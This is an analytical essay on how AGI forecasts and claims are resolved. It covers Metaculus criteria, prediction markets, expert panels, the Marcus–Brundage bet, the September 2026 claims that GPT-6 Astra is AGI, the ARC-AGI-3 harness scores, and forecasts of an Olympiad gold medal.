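People who forecast AGI in public are usually bound by rules that someone wrote years earlier, whereas OpenAI and Microsoft could renegotiate their AGI clause when it became awkward. Suppose that in early 2027 OpenAI releases a model that can do almost any office job but can't control a robot, and never calls it AGI. A contract that pays if OpenAI announces AGI would pay nothing, while a question about expert opinion would depend on how a panel voted. The best-known question on Metaculus could stay open until someone had shown the model exploring an Atari game from the 1980s. A bet between two prominent commentators might depend on whether the model could write a prizewinning book.

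### Four tests and one system

About 1,800 people have made forecasts on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020). The question originally had a more ambitious title, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*. In that wording, a system counts as AGI if it can do four things, all of which a typical college-educated person could easily do:

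- It reliably passes a Turing test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize".
- It scores at least 90 percent on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as the WinoGrande data set. A typical item is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", and the system has to say what is too big.
- It matches the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, as it was between about 2015 and 2020. It may see only images of the pages, and its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
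- It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explores all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

A single "unified" system has to do all this, so a collection of four specialised programs behind one menu does not qualify. The system should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or name the objects it sees while it plays.

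The question can resolve through a demonstration or through a "confident credible statement by its developers" that an existing system meets the criteria. The statement would have to be about the question's four tests, so simply saying that AGI has arrived would not be enough. If people disagree about a system, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote.

### Which conditions AI has met

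In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, said the Atari game was the only requirement left. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT. Even if he was right about each, he cited three different models, and the question requires a single one. A newer model can presumably do whatever the older ones could, but someone still has to demonstrate that or credibly say so.

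The SAT is the easiest case, since hardly anyone doubts that the best models can do this level of mathematics. The limit of ten exams in the training data is more of a problem, because developers train their models on much of the public web, which is full of practice papers, and rarely list what they used. A strict judge could reject every large language model on these grounds, but a sensible one would probably overlook the limit because the models can also solve problems that nobody had published before their training.

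Mollick overstated GPT-3's performance if WinoGrande is the standard. OpenAI's papers report WinoGrande scores of about 78 percent for GPT-3 and about 88 percent for GPT-4, both below the required 90. GPT-3 came much closer on the original, smaller Winograd challenge, which may be what he had in mind. Stronger models have probably since passed both versions.

The Turing test condition is much harder to judge. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, an online essay, reconstructs the format of the 2018 contest. In each of four rounds, a judge questioned one program and one person for 25 minutes, and a program had to fool half of the four judges to win silver. In Jones and Bergen's test, which GPT-4.5 passed, the interrogators were students and online workers, and conversations lasted at most five minutes. Metaculus' administrators have said they interpret the condition as an adversarial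 test with reasonably well-informed judges, so GPT-4.5's pass doesn't clearly meet it.

Even the original contest would have been an unreliable test. Suppose a program is so humanlike that each judge can only guess, and so has a one-half chance of being fooled. The program would have a 69 percent chance of fooling at least two of the four judges, which is enough to win silver. A much weaker program that fools each judge a quarter of the time would win silver 26 percent of the time. The word "reliably" suggests that a system should pass more than once, but the question doesn't specify how often.

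Nobody can now win the Loebner Prize itself, because the organisers discontinued the contest after holding it in 2019 in a format without judges. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) attracted five forecasters and resolved as Ambiguous about a month after it opened. The AGI question survived because it requires only a test of the same type, which anyone could organise. In Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, which had closed to forecasts by December 2024, 791 forecasters put the chance of a pass at 60 percent.

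The remaining test is *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player explores an underground pyramid and collects keys. The game awards points so rarely that a program learning by trial and error gets little guidance about which moves help. Specialised programs have explored all the rooms, but only after far more than 100 hours of play. In 2020 the 100-hour limit made the game a reasonable proxy for learning something new quickly. However, a language model may already have read maps and walkthroughs, and the rules limit only its playing time.

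A passing run would therefore be weaker evidence of quick learning than it would have been in 2020. The lack of a passing run is also weak evidence that the best models couldn't manage one, because developers gain little from showing that their model can play a game from 1984. Similarly, a developer could probably train a model to hide its superhuman knowledge in a Turing test, but most customers don't want that. The question measures what someone has shown or claimed, which may lag well behind what someone could show with a few weeks' work.

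### Why the median moved

Metaculus combines its forecasters' answers into a median, the date by which they collectively give the event a 50 percent chance of having happened. The Decoder once reported a median of January 2026, compared with October 2042 about a year earlier. January 2026 passed with the question still open. The table shows the median on five later dates, and the median for a stricter question about "the first general AI system".

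| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2025 | April 2027 | – |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median forecast for weakly general AI moved 16 months later, even though AI models improved a great deal. Time passing without a qualifying system can be enough to produce such a shift, so it doesn't necessarily mean that forecasters became more pessimistic about AI.

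In August 2025 the forecasters gave the event a 25 percent chance of happening by 9 January 2026, 50 percent by 19 April 2027 and 75 percent by 5 June 2030. Drawing straight lines between these points gives about 36 percent by 26 July 2026. Someone who held this forecast, and learned only that the event had not happened by that date, would have to discard that 36 percent. Her new median would be the date when her old forecast reached 68 percent (36 plus half of the remaining 64), which is about July 2029.

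The actual median in July 2026 was August 2028, almost a year earlier than that. So the new models may well have made the forecasters more optimistic, while the passage of time pushed their median later. The calculation is rough because the true curve between the quartiles isn't straight and the median combines many people's views, some of them out of date. But it shows that the median can move later without anyone losing confidence in AI.

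What the new models were better at also matters. Progress in programming or research mathematics gives no reason to change the forecast on a question that requires a Turing test and an Atari game, unless it makes people expect someone to run those tests.

Between July and late October 2026, the median date on Metaculus moved almost a year earlier, and the median for the stricter question moved almost two years earlier. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during that period, which is the most obvious explanation, though the medians alone aren't enough to confirm it.

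The October forecast gave a 25 percent chance that weakly general AI would be dated 23 September 2026 or earlier, though that day was already a month in the past. Some of this probability may come from people who hadn't updated their forecasts. But a past date can also be a sensible forecast, because the question resolves to the date when someone first publicly described the qualifying system, even if the judges rule much later. A forecaster who thought that Astra could pass all four tests, and that someone would eventually prove it, should have put some probability on early September.

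### The stricter question

The criteria for the stricter question appear in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, a copy on a site where people trade with play money. Again, one system has to do everything, but the tasks only have to be possible for "at least some humans":

- It passes a two-hour Turing test in which people can exchange text, images and audio. The judges have instructions to ask difficult questions and expose the machine.
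- It assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from human-readable instructions and using suitable robotic hardware.
- It averages at least 90 percent on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, and at least 75 percent in every subject.
- It solves at least 90 percent of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, with one attempt at each.

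These rules fix some weaknesses of the earlier ones. They don't depend on the format of a defunct contest, and one successful demonstration is enough for the Turing test and the model car. The 75 percent minimum prevents a system from offsetting a very low score in one subject with high scores in the others. But Metaculus' administrators still have to judge whether a Turing test was well designed, and a committee of three can again settle the whole question by majority vote.

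The model car requirement affects the meaning of a forecast on this question more than any other requirement does. A system that could do every office job would fail if it couldn't handle small plastic parts. The requirement is defensible, since some reasonable definitions of AGI include manual skill, but it makes the forecast date a poor guide to when AI will transform office work.

Another Metaculus question suggests that the forecasters see this too. They expected the first superintelligent AI about 28 months after weakly general AI. Counting from September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before their median for a system that meets the stricter rules, so taken at face value, superintelligence would arrive before "general AI". Medians from separate questions can't strictly be added together, and only 357 people answered the one about superintelligence, so the forecasts may just be inconsistent.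 But the order would also make sense if many forecasters expect robots, or somebody willing to stage the tests, to arrive later than the intelligence.

Metaculus also asks what the world will be like five years after AGI, including how fast the economy will grow and how many Americans will have jobs. The answers depend on what counts as AGI. Employment might look much as it does today five years after a model explores an Atari game, but probably not five years after AI can do nearly all work.

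### Contracts on an announcement

Polymarket and Kalshi are exchanges where people trade contracts on future events. A contract typically pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 30 cents corresponds to roughly a 30 percent chance. Polymarket has a contract on whether OpenAI will announce before 2027 that it has achieved AGI, and Kalshi has one that covers any company.

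These contracts resolve on whether someone declares AGI, so nobody has to define AGI to settle them. A clear example is a Metaculus question on whether OpenAI would claim, within 30 days of releasing GPT-5, that the model was AGI. It resolved as No, which was correct whether or not GPT-5 was AGI.

In March 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that AGI had been achieved. The price of the Polymarket contract rose from 15 to 30 percent, although the contract was about what OpenAI would say and Huang's opinion could not settle it.

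The remark could still have been relevant evidence. If a well-known executive claims AGI has been achieved and isn't ridiculed, OpenAI might feel freer to do the same. But a rise from 15 to 30 percent requires strong evidence, because it multiplies the odds by about 2.4, from 15:85 to 30:70. A trader who made this change because of Huang's remark alone would have to think he was 2.4 times as likely to make it if OpenAI was going to announce AGI that year as if it wasn't. That is hard to believe, since Huang sells the chips that AI companies use and has his own reasons to praise what AI can do. Some traders probably reacted to the word "AGI" without considering who had said it, or expected others to do so and push up the price.

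Huang's remark is harder to judge under a contract that covers any company, because he runs Nvidia. A careful question writer would specify whether a chief executive's opinion in conversation counts as a company announcement, and whether the company must claim that it built the AGI itself.

Even someone who does speak for OpenAI can be unclear. In September its president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and a journalist had to ask him whether this was a formal declaration (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). A trader who correctly predicted both the model and the mood at its launch could still lose money over whether such a statement counts as an announcement.

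A contract on an announcement can also resolve as Yes because a company exaggerates, or as No because a company has built AGI but prefers not to use the word. OpenAI, for example, might avoid the word to keep regulators from paying attention. The company's executives largely control the result, which is not true of a test score from an independent laboratory. A price of 30 percent is therefore mostly a forecast of whether they will say they have built AGI.

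### A panel's opinion

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs large surveys of experts, asks when most of its panel will agree that AGI exists. It defines AGI as an AI system that does better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that the panel would agree before 2100. Assuming agreement by then, the experts' median date was 2050. The median for superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, was 2047.

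The 2050 date applies only if the panel agrees at some point this century, so it doesn't mean that experts expect AGI by 2050. Multiplying the 80 percent chance of agreement by one half gives roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50 percent only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 percent, which must be later than 2050. These figures are approximate because the median expert on one question need not be the median expert on the other.

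The question measures acceptance by a particular panel of experts. Its advantage is that the panel can use common sense. If a model can do every office job but nobody has had it play *Montezuma's Revenge*, the experts can ignore the game. They can also discount a company's announcement, or a high score on a test whose answers were in the training data.

The same freedom makes the result depend on who is on the panel. Suppose 48 percent of members think AGI exists, and over the next year several sceptics retire and younger researchers who use the latest models every day replace them. The share could rise to 52 percent without any new system or change of mind. Few of the 2026 respondents will still be on a panel in 2070, so they are partly forecasting the opinions of future members, some of whom haven't been born yet.

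The panel may also agree late. Because the definition includes the word "every", a sceptic can say no as long as the best people in one occupation still do better than AI. If AI outperformed nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers in 2030 but only average psychotherapists until 2045, the panel would be right to withhold its agreement for fifteen years, even though most of the economic effects might have arrived long before then. Forecasters also have to allow for a delay between a system meeting the definition and people accepting that it does.

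### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

At the end of 2024 Gary Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and was much more optimistic about AI. It covers what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027 and lists ten tasks:

1. Watch a new film, follow the plot and summarise it without making anything up.
2. Read a new novel and answer questions about its plot and characters.
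3. Write short biographies and obituaries without obvious fabrications.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human involvement.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, on the same condition.
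9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, also on that condition.
10. Convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

If AI can do at least eight, Brundage wins and Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At these odds, Brundage would need to be about 91 percent sure of winning to expect to break even, though people also make public bets to draw attention to their views.

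A list of this kind measures breadth, and it is less fragile than the Metaculus questions because it doesn't require a perfect score. If one task turns out to be badly worded or nobody tests it, Brundage can still win with eight of the other nine. On Metaculus, one obsolete condition can keep the whole question from resolving. Suppose a system can do everything on both lists, but each item has an independent 10 percent chance of not counting because of a technicality. The system would have a 66 percent chance of meeting all four Metaculus conditions and a 93 percent chance of getting credit for at least eight of the ten tasks.

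The threshold is still demanding, because three of the tasks require work at the level of a major prize. Brundage can miss only two tasks, so he needs AI to do at least one of these three even if it does the other seven. That task could decide the bet, but the wording is least helpful for judging these three. Nobody can look up whether a book is "Pulitzer-caliber" if it hasn't won a Pulitzer, and juries disagree about the books that have. It is easier to count the lines in a program, but still hard to show that 10,000 of them contain no bugs.

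Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of Marcus's requirements look more like superintelligence than AGI. That is a fair criticism of the list as a definition of AGI, since hardly any well-educated adult could do the prize-level tasks. It is a weaker criticism of the bet, because Brundage knew the tasks when he accepted it. Forrester also says that Marcus helped to write a definition of AGI and "then shifted the debate" to the bet. But Marcus made the bet about ten months before the ten-domain definition came out, so he did not invent a harder standard after seeing the newest models. Both standards were available to him in September 2026, and he cited the bet, which includes Nobel-level work.

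## GPT-6 Astra and the claim that AGI has arrived

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and that month several prominent people said that AGI had arrived with it, or might have. They had different ideas of what AGI requires, and the most confident of them did not work for OpenAI.

### Four days in September

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, called Astra the world's "most intelligent and aligned model" and published its scores on dozens of benchmarks. It did not claim that Astra was AGI, but it did claim that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, meaning that the model's score is so close to the maximum that the test can measure little further improvement.

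Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further in a briefing to reporters the same day. He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era." He also said that AGI had come in bits and pieces rather than in one big moment, and that it would be "reasonable" to call Astra the first AGI (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*).

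Brockman was less definite in an interview recorded before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said the model to cross "most people's AGI threshold" might be the previous one, Astra or the next one. Some accounts left out these qualifications. The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, is blunter than anything in the interview.

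On Sunday 6 September Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, posted "AGI has arrived" on X and congratulated OpenAI. According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), he was replying to the head of Crusoe, who had called Abilene, Texas, where Crusoe built OpenAI's data centre, "the birthplace of AGI". Huang added that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were coming. Nvidia had also invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, so he had two financial reasons to praise the model. TechSpot notes that he had already declared AGI once that year, before Astra, citing the popularity of AI agents.

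None of these statements is a formal declaration by a company that it has built AGI. OpenAI did not claim this in its launch announcement, and Huang was talking about another company's product. Brockman's closing remarks come closest, because he was OpenAI's president and was speaking at an official briefing, but he described a personal belief and left others to judge. A forecasting question about whether OpenAI has announced AGI should probably not resolve as Yes on this evidence, unless its rules count an executive's opinion. Brockman's remarks also did not affect what OpenAI owed Microsoft, because the companies had dropped their AGI clause in April.

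OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently taken another position on a podcast. Information Age reports that he called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", said it was "sort of" here or at least close, and thought declaring it would have no significance.

### Tests that Astra took, and tests that it didn't

On 10 September the AGI Society, which is linked to a long-running research conference on AGI, assessed Astra against the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted. According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, the report separates results from Astra, results from earlier models, estimates, and abilities for which it found no comparable test. The society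 concluded that the published evidence did not yet justify saying that Astra had reached AGI.

ARC-AGI-3 is the clearest case of a proposed test on which Astra achieved a near-perfect score under one set of conditions. Astra's scores on other tests vary widely. It scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 57.2 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions. OpenAI's own table lists a rival model, Claude Fable 5.1, at 65 percent on that exam.

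For the Turing test, the society had only evidence from earlier GPT models. A newer model may not do as well. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.5, though in longer conversations. Astra itself would have to be tested. It would also have to take the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to originate something that its designers cannot account for, because the society cites only earlier models for that test too.

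The survey of proposed tests that the society draws on also includes some that need a body. In the Wozniak Coffee Test, for example, a machine must enter a stranger's home and make a cup of coffee. None of the results in OpenAI's announcement involves a robot, so someone who relies on that test cannot yet say that Astra passed. Diario TI warns that the lack of a test result is not evidence that a system lacks the ability, and the coffee test is irrelevant to people who think AGI is purely cognitive.

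The society also refused to credit Astra with the proof of the Navier–Stokes problem that OpenAI announced within days, because OpenAI attributed the proof to a more capable internal model. Astra only helped to formalise and check it. The refusal matches the rule in Metaculus' questions that a single system must meet every condition.

### Astra and the Charter's definition

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", but reporters sometimes misstated this definition that month. The Next Web attributed to the Charter a phrase OpenAI used in 2023, "generally smarter than humans". Forlini recalled a definition that covers all economically valuable work, which is a far harder standard to meet than "most".

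Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* divides the Charter's definition into breadth and autonomy, and sees more progress in autonomy. Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which measures how well a model operates a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7 percent and took about 75 minutes. Astra scored lower on tests closer to paid work: 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam, which consists of realistic office tasks, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a multi-step workflow.

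These figures fall well short of showing that Astra meets the Charter's requirement, but they don't prove that it fails to. OpenAI published no human scores next to them, and most people might also fail more than half of AutomationBench. Even a perfect score would leave much unproven, because the benchmarks sample tasks that can be done on a computer and checked by a grader, while the Charter covers most paid work.

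Comparisons with earlier models are a bigger problem for anyone who dates AGI to Astra. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave Astra 61 points on its general index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and five fewer than Claude Fable 5.1. It replaced that version of the index with a harder one a day later. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* also reports that Astra scored about 80 Elo points higher than Sol on long office projects, but about 80 lower on a benchmark that weights tasks by their economic value. Elo is the rating system used in chess, and a deficit of 80 points means losing about 61 percent of direct comparisons. These results make it hard to identify an economic threshold that Astra meets and Sol does not.

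### What ARC-AGI-3 asks

The case for Astra rested largely on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In the benchmark, a model plays simple two-dimensional games, one move at a time, without instructions. It has to find out what the controls do, infer the goal and plan how to reach it. The games require no language or specialist knowledge, and people can solve all of them.

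The score depends on efficiency as well as success. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished it. If the median is 40, a model that takes 80 actions has needed twice as much experience to learn the game and loses credit.

A score of 100 percent is therefore better than a typical person's. People who give up on a level get nothing for it, and about half of those who finish take more actions than the median. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) uses the official gameplay logs to estimate that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human score, but the scoring method itself puts the average well below 100 percent.

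### Why Astra has two scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another, both on non-public games. The harnesses differ in what the model can remember.

A language model keeps nothing from one request to the next unless the software sends it again. Before each move, models such as Astra reason privately at length, then output an action and perhaps a short note. The Standard harness sends back the notes the model kept, but not the private reasoning. OpenAI examined the official harness in July and found that Sol could see its past moves but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part, which might include the moves in which the model had learned the controls.

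The Provider Adapter harness uses two features of OpenAI's programming interface. One keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and the other summarizes the history when it gets too long instead of cutting off the beginning. The table gives Astra's scores in percent at each reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
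|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The effort setting hardly matters with the adapter, which suggests that Astra can usually work out the games and that its main difficulty in the Standard harness is retaining what it has worked out. The same difficulty may explain why Astra scored higher in that harness with reasoning off than on low effort, though this is only a guess. With private reasoning off, a model has to think in visible text, which the harness can preserve, whereas on low effort it may do some of its thinking in private and lose it.

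ARC Prize regards the two scores as measuring different things. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, so its scores can be compared across companies. The adapter score measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. The comparable scores for Astra and Sol are 62.7 and 7.8 percent, both from the Standard harness. In its launch table, OpenAI instead put Astra's 99.9 percent next to Sol's 7.8 and noted in a footnote that Astra had run with two settings changed. In July, the same two changes had raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

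The argument for the adapter is that human players also remember what they were thinking a minute ago, and that customers use the model with these features switched on. OpenAI says the settings do not specifically target the benchmark. ARC Prize replies that a future AGI should also be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions, by deciding for itself what to write down. I think the adapter's score better reflects what Astra can do in practice, while the Standard score is better evidence of how far it has moved ahead of other models. Even 62.7 percent is above OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester, though the two figures come from different sets of games.

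However, a near-perfect score with a helpful harness may not distinguish Astra from earlier models. Strands Agents, which develops a rival harness, says its harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16 to 99.95 percent. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and a harness can contribute more than memory. But if the claim is right, anyone who treats a score of 99.9 percent as the arrival of AGI has to explain why Opus 5 in a good harness was not already AGI.

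OpenAI also changed five figures in its announcement after publication, according to The Next Web, which cites Fortune's comparison of archived copies. Astra's reported rate of false claims on one internal test went from 4.2 percent to 2 percent, then back to 4.2 percent. An embargoed draft had put its ARC-AGI-3 score at 98.6 percent, which matches the adapter's result at maximum effort, so OpenAI may simply have switched from that result to the best one at any effort level. The company told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points from run to run.

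### Saturation and AGI

ARC Prize called Astra's results a major milestone but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Its reasons are that the games are small, the same action always has the same effect, and each game has a fixed goal, none of which is true of the world in general. It had already said when it released the benchmark that a saturated score would not be proof of AGI.

Before the release, ARC Prize wrongly expected AI to remain less efficient than people, needing many more actions even when it solved a game. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average.

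Earlier versions of the benchmark went through a similar cycle. ARC-AGI-1 consists of static puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5 percent on it in its most expensive configuration. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, considered this a breakthrough but did not think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some very easy tasks. ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025, and some sceptics cited o3's score of 3 percent on it as evidence that AGI was not close. Astra now scores 95 percent on the same test and Sol 92.5 percent. If o3's low score was evidence against AGI, Astra's high score is at least weak evidence for it.

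Chollet wrote in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. By that rule, making a new version of the benchmark each time AI beats the last one is a fair way to check, even though it looks like the AI effect. This holds only if ARC Prize would concede that AGI had arrived once it could no longer make a new version.

### What the critics and supporters disagreed about

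People who argue over Astra may disagree about what it can do, which abilities AGI requires, or how well a system must perform. Most of the September arguments were about the last two.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, made the most checkable objection. He told Information Age that he would eat his hat if there weren't trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, because he needs only one example from an unlimited supply of tasks. Whether one example matters depends on the threshold for AGI. It matters to Walsh because he takes AGI to mean matching all human cognitive abilities, but someone who requires only most of them could accept his example and still call Astra AGI.

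Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google disagrees with Walsh about the definition of AGI and with Huang about when it arrived. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, quotes him as saying that we got AGI "when we started to have language". He treats generality and performance as separate dimensions, so a pocket calculator can be superhuman but narrow. He considers the first large language models general, though barely articulate, because predicting the next word of any text requires knowledge of almost everything. On this view, AGI already existed before September, and Astra is a better AGI than its predecessors.

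Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, also disputes the definition but reaches the opposite conclusion. He thinks a truly intelligent system would learn and reason better than people after training on far less text than they read. Today's models train on a large part of the internet, so in his view they don't qualify, however well they perform. The disagreement is over whether AGI has to learn efficiently from the start or only has to end up capable. ARC-AGI-3 is only partly relevant, because it counts the moves a model needs to learn a game but not the text it was trained on.

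Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, has used Astra and says it does nothing he couldn't do himself, though it works faster. He also says it lacks a creative spark. Matching his abilities would be consistent with human-level intelligence, so his objection depends on creativity. He treats creativity as part of the definition of AGI and says Astra doesn't have it. Whether Astra is creative is a question of fact, but people would first need to agree on what counts as creative.

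Gary Marcus does not seem to dispute that Astra is a real advance. In the Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, gleem quotes his early reaction that the model looked "pretty impressive". Marcus felt vindicated because Astra builds symbolic models of the world, which he had long recommended. ARC Prize did observe this when Astra wrote its notes on the games in a compact algebraic shorthand of its own, recording for instance which piece to extend and by how much. Marcus objected that Huang offered "no evidence and no definitions", as Forrester reports. Without a definition, nobody can say whether Huang's claim is true, so it isn't clear that the two disagree about what Astra can do.

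Forrester, a research and advisory firm, judged Astra by criteria it had published in August 2025 and concluded that AGI was here but "barely competent". It defines AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating with people and machines, and building tools. Publishing the criteria 13 months in advance was good practice, but Forrester applied them itself, and the threshold is low. The first of its four stages requires a system to carry out related tasks over days, notice gaps in its own knowledge, and refine its actions using memory and self-critique. But the system needs to be effective only within a specific domain and under close supervision, and many people would call such a system narrow AI.

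Some of Forrester's evidence is also weaker than it looks. Forrester mentions the score of 62.7 percent together with the claim that Astra wrote its own software libraries while playing, but according to ARC Prize, Astra wrote them in a third harness, which let it run code. Forrester also says AGI came a year earlier than anyone thought remotely possible, although its own forecast for this stage was 2026 to 2030.

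Forrester concedes that Astra loses what it learns in a session when the session ends. Hendrycks and colleagues consider that a serious gap, and notes in a file a workaround. Brockman told Stratechery that what matters is whether a system can learn and adapt to its user's needs, and that whether the memory is in the model or on a scratchpad is a detail. They disagree about the definition, in much the same way as in the dispute over the harnesses, because they differ on whether memory supplied by software counts as part of the system's intelligence.

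### Whether the claim gained acceptance

By late October there was little sign that AGI had arrived. After OpenAI abandoned the planned release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that independent researchers and benchmark creators still had doubts. Some attributed Astra's record scores to heavily optimised prompts. For ARC-AGI-3, the difference in memory is the better-supported explanation.

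No one appears to have surveyed a broad group of experts on whether Astra is AGI. The nearest substitute is Metaculus, where the median forecaster in late October did not expect even "weakly general AI" until September 2027. But the Metaculus question depends on four specific tests, and many forecasters might answer differently if asked simply whether AGI had arrived.

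## Mathematics: the Olympiad gold medal and the claimed proofs of 2026

Mathematicians agree far more on what makes a proof correct than AI researchers do on what makes a system AGI, so a forecast that AI will prove a certain theorem by a certain date should be easy to settle. In 2025 and 2026, it was mostly easy to tell whether the mathematics was right, but people kept arguing about who deserved the credit and how much a proof is worth if nobody understands it.

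### Forecasts of a gold medal

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest for school students from more than 100 countries. As Scientific American explains, contestants get three problems on each of two days. Each problem is worth seven points and requires a written proof, which can run to several pages.

In late 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both write on AI risk, used the Olympiad to test a disagreement. Christiano expected AI to improve fairly smoothly, while Yudkowsky thought sudden jumps more likely. Christiano gave AI about an 8 percent chance of being able to win gold by the 2025 Olympiad, and Yudkowsky gave it 16 percent or more. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the superforecasters put the chance of gold by 2025 at 2.3 percent and the experts put it at 8.6 percent.

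AI systems reached the gold-medal score in July 2025. Yudkowsky's forecast of 16 percent gets a Brier score of 0.71, the experts' forecast 0.84, Christiano's 0.85 and the superforecasters' 0.95. All are much worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50 percent, though a single result is weak evidence of anyone's skill. This result favours Yudkowsky over Christiano by two to one, because Yudkowsky gave twice the probability to what happened. Someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right about the pace of AI should now put the odds at about 67 to 33 in Yudkowsky's favour.

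### Who graded the answers

OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, according to The Express Tribune's *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (2025). Each scored 35 out of 42 points, the minimum a student needed for gold that year.

Because there were no points to spare, the choice of graders mattered. IntuitionLabs' *AI Reasoning* says that three former Olympiad medallists graded OpenAI's answers and agreed on the scores. OpenAI had chosen them. The Olympiad's own graders marked Google DeepMind's answers by the standards they apply to students. If they had also marked OpenAI's and taken off a single point, its gold would have become silver. However, the choice of graders is less worrying than it would be for a secret test, because OpenAI published its answers and any mathematician could look for mistakes.

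The organisers could judge the proofs that Google DeepMind submitted, but they said they could not verify how much computing power or human help had gone into them.

### How the wording changes the result

The models reached the score for a gold medal. News reports said that they had won gold medals, but the contest admits only students, whom countries enter in teams. A forecasting question that required an AI to enter officially and receive a medal would still be open.

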